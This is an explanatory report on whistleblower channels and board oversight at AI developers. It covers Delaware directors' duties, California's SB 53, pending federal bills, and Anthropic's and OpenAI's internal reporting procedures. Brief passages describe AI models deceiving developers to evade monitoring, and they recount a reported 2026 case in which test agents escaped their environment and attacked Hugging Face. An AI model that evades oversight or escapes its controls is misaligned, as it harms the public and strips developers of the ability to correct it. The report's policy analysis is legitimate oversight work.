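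A month later, on 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back or recorded their removal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, audited Boeing's production and alleged 97 breaches of its requirements, including many quality control breaches by Boeing and its supplier.

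The most relevant review of employee reporting came from a panel of experts that the FAA had appointed under a law passed after the crashes. The panel began work in 2023, so its February 2024 report did not investigate the blowout. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Some interviewees, including employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of the certifying employees to shield them from pressure. The panel considered this an improvement but thought managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

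Boeing had a board safety committee and a confidential channel, but some employees still did not trust the channel. Shareholders sued again, and on 13 August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and the Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to warnings in the directors' papers. Zurn wrote that most of these warnings described general risks that management was already addressing, or problems unrelated to the missing bolts. She was wary of treating thorough reports as evidence of disloyalty, because that would punish directors for doing what *Caremark* requires.

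The complaint also alleged retaliation against whistleblowers and quality inspectors. Zurn did not count the alleged incidents as warnings, because the shareholders had not claimed that the board knew of them or that it had acted in bad faith by failing to set up a system for reporting them to directors. A board can thus meet its duty with a committee, a timetable and regular reports from management, even if individual complaints never reach it.

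### AI developers incorporated in Delaware

The duty to monitor applies to directors of every Delaware corporation, including those whose shares are not listed, such as Blue Bell. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors owe it too. The Blue Bell and Boeing decisions concerned ice cream and aircraft, so applying them to AI safety is an inference. For a company that mainly sells AI models, the safety of those models looks as central as food safety was to Blue Bell. The argument is harder to make for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

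The difficulty is Zurn's distinction between legal and business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they have wide discretion over lawful risks. She cited an earlier ruling that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations, but an engineer who warns that an AI model could help someone build a weapon may be describing a terrible outcome without any breach of law. Directors who heard the warning and released the model could call that a business judgement. A statute on AI safety would weaken this defence, because a report that the company was breaking it would concern a legal risk. A voluntary safety policy would weaken it less, unless some law required the company to follow the policy.

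Both developers are also public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company are expected to serve its shareholders, but directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore delay a profitable model on safety grounds without having to argue that the delay will pay for itself.

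Public benefit status adds to the directors' duty to monitor, but the added duty is hard to enforce. Members of the public cannot sue under the statute. Shareholders can challenge how directors balanced competing interests only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to strike the balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty in determining directors' personal liability. A board that ignored a safety complaint would probably face more legal risk under *Caremark* than under the public benefit statute.

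Employees cannot sue the directors under either body of law, although their complaints may become evidence for shareholders who inspect the board's records. A complaint can later count as a warning the directors ignored if it reached them, but usually not if it stopped with management. A cautious general counsel might therefore prefer to give the board summaries. After the 2026 decision, that looks fairly safe as long as the board has a working system and did not design it in bad faith to keep complaints out.

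## California's SB 53: an anonymous channel for catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turns some voluntary safety promises into legal duties. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they fail to follow it. An engineer who reports that a company skipped a test promised in its framework is therefore reporting a breach of the law, which directors cannot easily treat as a business judgement. The Act also requires these developers to give some employees an anonymous channel for reporting such breaches and certain dangers that break no law.

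Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the channel requirement has applied since January 2026. The requirement covers large frontier developers, those that have at least begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Outsiders cannot always tell who qualifies, because companies often don't disclose how much computing power they use. As of late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI as a publicly known large frontier developer, though Anthropic has also written a procedure under the law.

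### Who may report, and about what

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code requires a large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose information", according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*.

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Act recognises four kinds of incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it leads to death, injury or loss of property. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The third is loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.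 The definition of a covered employee depends on the person's job, so an employee can qualify even if no incident has happened.

A covered employee can use the channel to report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. These include the duties to follow the published framework, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

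The employee can also report that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes even a devastating cyberattack if a person directs the model to carry it out.

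To use the channel, an employee need only believe "in good faith" that the information shows such a danger or breach. Protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" the same thing, so an honest belief must also have some objective basis. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the section if the company identified and dismissed them. This is an odd result for a channel intended to catch problems early, when an engineer may have only a worrying pattern in a few test results.

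### What happens to a report

Suppose a tester at a large frontier developer learns that her team stopped checking a new model for weapons-related skills before finishing the tests promised in the company's framework, and she reports this anonymously. The company must send her a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. She can receive these updates anonymously only through a two-way system, such as the PIN-based hotlines that many companies use, so the law in effect requires one.

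The wording implies that the company will investigate but does not expressly require it to. It also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could send the tester "still under review" every month until after it had released the model.

Section 1107.1 also requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is more than directors received at Wells Fargo, where they were given categories and brief entries in long papers. Because the wording refers to the disclosures themselves, a company that gave its board only a count of reports would have trouble showing that it had complied.

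The tester's report could still take almost three months to reach a director. Enron would have met that timetable, because its directors knew of Sherron Watkins's letter within eleven weeks. The section has no faster route for urgent reports, so if a company is deciding whether to release a model next week, its directors might not see the report until after the release.

If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share the report with that person. The exception removes the accused from the quarterly distribution but does not expressly stop them from running the channel, choosing the investigator or supervising the people who write the response. It also works badly when an employee accuses the whole board. If the employee alleges that every director knowingly approved an unlawful release, the section does not require the company to share the report with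 any of them.

### Comparison with Section 301

| | Section 301 and the SEC rule | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the channel | The audit committee | The company |
| Who may use it | Anyone may complain; all employees may do so anonymously | Covered employees |
| Subject matter | Accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing | Dangers from catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's transparency rules |
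| Anonymity | Employees may report confidentially and anonymously | Employees may report anonymously; no rule on keeping a known reporter's name confidential |
| Feedback | None required | Monthly update to the reporter |
| Timing | No deadlines | Reports and responses go to officers and directors at least quarterly |
| Independence of the recipient | Committee members must be independent, but executives may receive reports first | None required; the company may withhold a report from an officer or director it accuses |
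| Enforcement | The stock exchange can delist the company | Employees can sue over retaliation; no penalty specifically for a poor channel |

SB 53 improves on Section 301 in feedback and timing. The tester learns each month whether anyone is looking into her report, while an accounting clerk who uses a hotline may never hear what became of hers. If the tester gets poor answers, she can go to the California attorney general or a federal authority with the same protection she would have when reporting internally.

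SB 53's weakness is that it makes the company, which normally means its executives, responsible for providing the channel, whereas Section 301 gives that duty to independent directors, even if many of them delegate the work to management. Under SB 53's rules, Kenneth Lay could have sent an anonymous version of Watkins's letter to his general counsel, had Vinson & Elkins review it on narrow terms, posted monthly updates and told the directors in October. A court might decide that this process was not "reasonable", but SB 53's channel rules contain nothing more specific that would have prevented it. A developer can still go further than the law requires and give the channel to its independent directors.

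The internal channel matters most when a company poses a catastrophic risk without breaking the law. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act in such cases, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The developer's own directors may then be the only people able to stop a release.

### The main criticisms

Luskin (2025) objected in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents. The SEC had rejected a similar limit when a law firm asked it to confine anonymous complaints to financial reporting staff. California's limit could exclude an engineer in another department who notices that a test was faked.

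LawAI thinks the definition of a covered employee is broad enough to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety, possibly including anyone responsible for information security. Employees in California who fall outside the definition are still protected by an older provision, section 1102.5, when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. A product engineer who isn't covered would therefore be protected if she reported that the company had violated its safety framework, but not if she reported a danger that broke no law, and the company would not have to let her use the anonymous channel.

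These replies do less to address the concern about anonymity. If only a small safety team can use the channel, the company has few people to suspect, and the law does not expressly forbid it from trying to identify the reporter. Opening the channel to all staff would make each reporter safer and bring in more information.

The history of Sarbanes-Oxley also suggests that courts and agencies may read an unclear definition narrowly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the senators who wrote Sarbanes-Oxley's protection against retaliation complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries. The Supreme Court later held that the protection also covers employees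 of a listed company's contractors.

SB 53's most serious omission is protection for outside evaluators. Developers give these organisations early access to models to test for dangerous abilities, and the evaluators' staff may be the first to see a bad result or notice that the developer has misreported one. Ganz and Koch wrote in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators cut protections for evaluators from the bill at the last minute, so a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from taking a concern to a regulator or even to the developer's board. Ganz and Koch both work on protections for AI whistleblowers and have a side in the debate, but the law does leave evaluators out.

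Luskin called the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, arbitrary and difficult to prove. LawAI observes that a risk to 49 people would not qualify, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person. The single-incident rule also excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people separately over several months.

Luskin went too far in suggesting that an employee must show more than a good faith belief. The internal channel requires only that belief, and even protection against retaliation depends on what the employee reasonably believed, not on what a court later finds. The catastrophic risk threshold also doesn't apply to reports that the company broke SB 53, so employees can report a false statement about catastrophic risk even if nobody was in danger. But an employee may not know these distinctions, and few people can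 estimate whether a new kind of failure might injure 40 people or 60. A company that wants early warnings has good reason to accept reports of risks well below the legal threshold.

The third criticism concerns the word "reasonable." LawAI argues that employees may avoid a channel run by in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. It also considers the quarterly reports to the board a safeguard, because they let directors oversee the channel. That safeguard depends on management passing on complete reports, and SB 53 does not require an outside auditor to compare what employees submitted with what directors received.

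California could defend SB 53's loose wording as the SEC defended its own, but the SEC left the design of complaint procedures to independent directors. SB 53 could have required companies to send every report, unedited, to one director outside management.

LawAI puts the state's penalty for breaking SB 53's whistleblower rules at no more than $10,000 per violation, far below the law's $1 million fines. The clause that sets the larger fines covers failures to publish required documents, report incidents or follow the framework, as well as false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not mention the internal channel, although a developer that promised one in its framework would presumably risk the larger fine by failing to provide it.

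Employees can also sue, under essentially the same test that the Supreme Court applied to Sarbanes-Oxley in *Murray v. UBS Securities*. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Luskin complained that the section does not specify back pay or compensation, but LawAI expects existing employment law to provide damages.

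An employee can have much more money at stake than the amount of any fine. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bars contracts that would stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to state or federal authorities, but it does not expressly protect a public warning like the one Kokotajlo wanted to give.

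### Enforcement by December 2026

California does not appear to have taken public action against any developer over its internal reporting channel in the law's first eleven months. This is weak evidence of compliance because developers do not have to publish how many reports they receive, and employees with a poor channel may not know what the law entitles them to.

The state has been more active on safety failures themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the state opened a formal investigation and was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

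Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still matter to the case, because an unfair competition claim in California can rest on the breach of another law. A company spokesperson replied that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

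Bonta alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. He also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims, and it is not publicly known whether any employee reported such signs through the internal channel. The threshold might have deterred some employees. An agent that escapes its test environment is evading its developer's control, but an employee relying on the catastrophic risk provision would also have had to believe that the escape indicated a danger of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

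### The federal whistleblower bill and New York's RAISE Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal the technology, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. An employee who suffered retaliation could win back their job and receive double back pay, and the company could not use an arbitration clause to keep the case out of court.

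The bill resembles Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act more than Section 301, because it protects people who report without requiring companies to build a channel. It has no casualty threshold and covers more people than SB 53. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but point out that it covers a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The bill does not define that phrase, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They also note that the bill would not protect an employee who reported a breach of SB 53, because it covers only breaches of federal law.

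In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if nobody objects. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found it unclear in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* what form the Democrats' work on AI would take.

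New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier AI developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and requires more detailed safety frameworks. Kodama and Chen describe it as otherwise quite similar to SB 53 but do not go through its provisions, so their comparison does not show whether it requires an internal reporting channel.

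### Would federal law displace the channel?

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers. The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, but would require developers to maintain whistleblower protections, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which cites Politico. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft reflected proposals it had already published, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

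Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has given the most direct answer on whistleblowing. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that the draft would let states address whistleblower laws and that any ambiguity would favour the states. He was defending his employer's proposal and promised to revise its language on state powers, but if his description is right, section 1107.1 would remain in force.

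The channel might still lose much of its use. Employees can use it to report two things, catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53's transparency rules, and the draft would override most of those rules. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who criticised the draft, expected it to undo most of the main state laws on frontier AI. Employees could then still report catastrophic dangers, but they could no longer use the channel to report that a developer had violated its own framework unless California amended the section. Section 1102.5 also covers federal law, so it would protect employees who reported breaches of the new federal rules, but it would not require companies to give them monthly updates or send their reports to the board.

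The FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, raises the same problem. It would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A reporting channel is not clearly any of these, but Trahan's office has described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as among those that federal law would replace, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

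Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep rules that protect people more than federal rules do. Under that approach, California could keep its channel and any stronger transparency rules that employees use the channel to enforce. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described state legislators, industry and privacy advocates as divided over how far federal law should override state law.

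## Anthropic's procedure for reports that it broke its own safety policy

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an internal channel for safety reports before California required one. The channel covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy sets out how Anthropic assesses those risks, which protections it will maintain, what it will publish and who approves its decisions.

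Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Under the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it. The officer also receives and deals with reports that Anthropic has broken the policy, so an employee may be reporting a decision to the person who approved it. Two of the company's co-founders have held the post, Sam McCandlish in 2024 and Jared Kaplan in December 2025.

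### From the hotline to the board

Under the policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. The relevant risks are that the model might act against its developer's intentions or automate research. An engineer might think, for example, that a new model reached that level of risk two months ago and that managers have avoided saying so.

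She can report this by email or through an anonymous hotline run by NAVEX, the vendor whose records Stubben and Welch studied. An Anthropic employee said online in 2024 that the hotline's link worked from a personal device, even after someone had left the company. The person reporting received a random password for exchanging messages with the company later.

The report goes to a case manager and then to the Responsible Scaling Officer or, since February 2026, to another senior leader whom the engineer picks from a list. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take proportionate action if it substantiates the report, and document the report and the findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic decides a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it may tell the public and must notify the board promptly, though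 the policy does not define "promptly".

The engineer's report could easily fail the first of those two tests. The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, and the officer could reply that Anthropic hasn't made one. That might be a fair reading of the policy even if the model is as dangerous as she thinks. The directors would then hear of her report as unsubstantiated in the next quarterly update, up to three months later. The policy doesn't specify whether they would see the report itself or only a line about it, like the brief entries Wells Fargo's audit committee received.

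### How the procedure changed

In May 2024, Anthropic announced in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that employees could report concerns anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer. It published the procedure itself 19 months later.

In the meantime, the best public description came from the employee who explained the hotline. Reports went to the officer by default, but someone who did not trust the officer could go to the board member responsible for reports, Daniela Amodei, who was also Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. When readers objected, the employee accepted that contacting her about her brother might be uncomfortable and offered to suggest adding another board member.

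In May 2025, in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to let staff notify the officer anonymously, to protect them from retaliation for reporting, and to provide a way to escalate complaints about the officer's conduct to at least one board member. Under the procedure it published that December, those complaints still went to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a board member.

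Anthropic released the next revision of the procedure internally in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The revision let employees choose among senior leaders when making a report, and it allowed informal inquiries about possible breaches. An informal inquiry would suit the engineer, who may be sure that the model is dangerous but unsure whether anyone has broken the policy.

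| | First recipient | Recipient for complaints about the officer | Updates to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's account, 2024 | The officer | The board, through Daniela Amodei | Not described |
| Procedure published in December 2025 | The officer | The president, who sat on the board | "Periodic" |
| Procedure revised in February 2026 | A senior leader chosen by the reporter from a list that includes the officer | At least one board member, under the parent policy | Quarterly |

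Anthropic carried over the promise about the board member in the last row into version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In that version, Anthropic also promised that staff could report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. It left the whole clause unchanged in the July version.

A board member can be an executive rather than an independent director. Daniela Amodei, an executive who sits on the board, would satisfy the clause, just as Kenneth Lay would have satisfied a similar one at Enron. Anthropic could therefore have met the clause without changing the recipient it named in December.

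### A better channel for a narrower policy

Version 3.0 also reduced what employees could report as a breach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not provide those measures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors.

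In 2025, an employee who thought Anthropic was about to release a model without adequate protections could have reported a breach of its commitment not to do so. Anthropic might have replied that its policy let it lower its protections if a competitor was reaching the same level of capability without equivalent ones. A breach has been harder to show since February 2026, because the policy has let Anthropic release a model it considers risky if it explains why the benefits justify the risks. The explanation must appear in a Risk Report, an assessment Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

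Several of Anthropic's other commitments also leave it enough discretion that they are difficult to violate. Its published safety goals are not binding. It may depart from the protections described in a Risk Report as long as it tracks and reports the noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. An employee who discovers that the company has stopped using one of those protections may therefore have found only a change to disclose in the next report, not a violation of the policy.

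The policy still contains firm commitments. Anthropic must maintain its existing protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board must explicitly approve the Risk Report. An employee who knew that executives had skipped that approval would have a clear breach to report. But an employee worried about a danger that Anthropic had disclosed and accepted would have little basis for a report under the noncompliance procedure.

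### Measured against Section 301

Anthropic's procedure includes much of what Section 301 requires for accounting complaints. It allows anonymous reports and provides for recording and handling them. Anthropic also promises to investigate every report and update the board each quarter, neither of which Section 301 requires. Anthropic handles its duties under California's SB 53 in separate documents.

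The published procedure does not make clear whether any report goes directly to an independent director. Anthropic redacted the recipients' names, so outsiders cannot check whether they include one. Anthropic could settle the question, with little loss of privacy, by publishing the recipients' positions without their names.

Section 301 doesn't guarantee that directors receive complaints directly either, but it makes an independent committee responsible for the procedures. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the parent policy, and the full board approves them. Independent directors may have had a large part in designing the channel, but the policy doesn't require their involvement.

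### Whether an expert executive should hear reports first

Some breaches are hard to understand without technical knowledge. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four shortfalls. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, which any director could understand. It had also left basic techniques out of some evaluations, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A dangerous model can look harmless if testers do not draw out its full abilities, but a director without technical knowledge might think the omission was minor.

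An officer who knows the field could see the problem at once and have the tests repeated that day. A part-time director would first have to find someone, probably at Anthropic, to explain it. Speed matters more here than in accounting, because a company can correct its accounts later but may be unable to undo the harm from a released model. Most complaints would also probably not accuse the officer, and an executive who learns of an honest mistake has good reason to fix it.

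The October 2024 review also illustrates the problem with relying on the company's own experts. Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It may have been right, but it was judging its own conduct. It responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval between them from three months to six, for the sensible reason that rushing made the tests worse. Still, the officer can respond to a complaint by proposing a looser rule, and the employee who complained may have thought the old rule was right.

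The conflict is greater when someone complains that a Risk Report understates a danger, because the chief executive and the officer jointly decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. If the officer investigates the complaint, the company repeats Enron's mistake of giving Sherron Watkins's complaint to Vinson & Elkins, the law firm that had approved many of the deals. Choosing another executive from the list solves the problem only if that person is willing to challenge the chief executive.

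The officer's expertise is a good reason to send them a report early, but not to send it to them alone. An independent director who received a copy at the same time could notice, without understanding the tests, that the investigator had approved the decision under investigation. The director could then ask for a different investigator while the officer dealt with any immediate danger.

### Outside assessments

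Outsiders knew little about the procedure until Anthropic published it. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic said it had a non-public whistleblowing policy and expected to share more soon.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had been campaigning for AI companies to publish such policies, and it responded to the December text within days. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the policy partial because it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct fell under internal policies that Anthropic had not published. The procedure also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, although AIWI wanted to clarify this. If it does, Anthropic gives outside evaluators a reporting route that California's legislators left out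 of SB 53.

AIWI counted Anthropic as the second of six major developers to publish a policy, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because the requirement for an internal channel in California's SB 53 took effect two weeks later. But SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish this procedure, and four of the six companies had still not published theirs.

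AIWI also warned that reporting internally is risky. It cited figures in which 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved employees who had gone to their company first. It also noted that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had started internally. Most retaliation cases would therefore involve internal reporters even if going only to the SEC were equally risky, and an employer cannot easily punish someone who went only to the SEC and whose name it never learned.

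Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how many were anonymous or how many it substantiated. AIWI asked for such figures and for rates of retaliation. Anthropic has committed to monitoring how well it follows the procedure, including through external reviews, so it should have at least some of these numbers.

METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked about the channel's use when it examined Anthropic's 2025 assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the further information it requested, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the assessment or the documents behind it. AIWI describes Anthropic's disclosures about the channel during this review as informal.

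Auditors of listed companies must ask both the audit committee and management a similar question, whereas METR got its answers from Anthropic's staff. METR has since reviewed the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, but those reviews cover the models' risks, not the complaint channel.

Anthropic promises to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This review is the closest thing to an audit of the channel. A thorough reviewer could trace complaints from the hotline to the board's papers, as an external auditor might. However, the review covers only procedure, so the reviewer could confirm that someone investigated the engineer's report without asking whether the conclusion was right. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the results. A reader commenting on *Anthropic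 reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the LessWrong forum's copy of the 2024 post, had suggested that an outside auditor read the complaint procedure and publish an opinion of it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also hear complaints. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. On paper, they are more independent of management than most audit committees are.

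The trustees receive every Risk Report and the internal feedback on it, and the board must consult them before changing the policy. When a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other companies' models, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers.

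The Trust has no stated role in complaints. The quarterly updates and prompt notices go to the board, and the policy does not name the trustees as recipients. The omission is strange because the trustees could act on some complaints without relying on management's investigation. If an employee told them that a Risk Report left out a bad test result, they could ask for an outside expert to examine it.

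Anthropic relies on employees to check its Risk Reports. It must commission an external review if a report covers a model capable enough to transform AI research and the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the risk. It expects staff who have read the full version to object if they think that much has been removed. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the full version to all staff with regular security clearance. It now guarantees access to only 200 employees, because some of the material is too sensitive to share widely. The change leaves fewer people able to spot an omission and makes it easier to guess who complained.

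## OpenAI's concerns policy and the warnings of 2026

Anthropic's published procedure covers breaches of one policy, while OpenAI also invites staff to report risks that break no rule. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. Later that year, the press reported that two employees had warned executives about weak monitoring of models under test. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to a committee of directors.

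### Two versions of the policy

OpenAI (2026) says it launched its anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. That June, eleven current and former employees signed an open letter whose requests to AI companies included an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*. The Integrity Line was anonymous, but its reports went to company staff. Senators also asked OpenAI that year how employees could raise concerns about safety and cybersecurity and whether any had done so, in a letter posted on the website of Senator Schatz's office.

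In its October 2024 policy, OpenAI (2024) limited AI safety reports to breaches of laws, regulations or company policies. An engineer's concern that the rules themselves were too weak counted only as a disagreement about policy. OpenAI referred such disagreements, including those about product launches, to the teams responsible.

OpenAI (2026) made AI safety a separate category in the January 2026 version of its concerns policy. The category covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society". Examples include weak monitoring, gaps in launch processes and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its models. Contractors can report too. Nobody has to estimate whether a failure might injure 50 people, as they might have to under California's SB 53.

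| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety concerns | Breaches of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern about a risk of harm |
| Where reports go | Managers, human resources, Legal or the Integrity Line | Misconduct: the same, plus Compliance and security investigators. Safety: normal discussion first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| When the Audit Committee hears | "Certain categories" go to it directly | Staff may notify it, depending on how serious the alleged misconduct is |
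| When the Safety and Security Committee hears | Not mentioned | When Compliance considers it appropriate |
| Feedback | Case by case, for people who give their names | Misconduct: normally an update within 30 days. Safety: notice that the review has ended |

OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, but it reviews safety concerns through a process that it says is "not considered a formal investigation". If an employee reports a bribe, the company checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to decide whether anyone broke a rule. If an employee reports that a model is dangerous, the Compliance team consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance may conclude that they are, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group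 (staff from across the company who assess risks and advise its leaders) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

This lighter treatment is defensible because people can disagree honestly about whether a model is safe, and an engineer may speak up sooner if she doesn't have to accuse anyone of misconduct. But Compliance examines who made the decision and what they knew, not whether they were right. If the responsible executives understood a risk and chose to accept it, an employee who thinks they were badly wrong may be unable to take the concern further.

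Compliance can also choose which process applies. The policy counts a breach of the law, or an intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies, as misconduct, but it lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a report that OpenAI had skipped a promised test could fit both categories. Depending on which process Compliance chose, the report might lead to interviews and findings or only to a conversation with the team that skipped the test.

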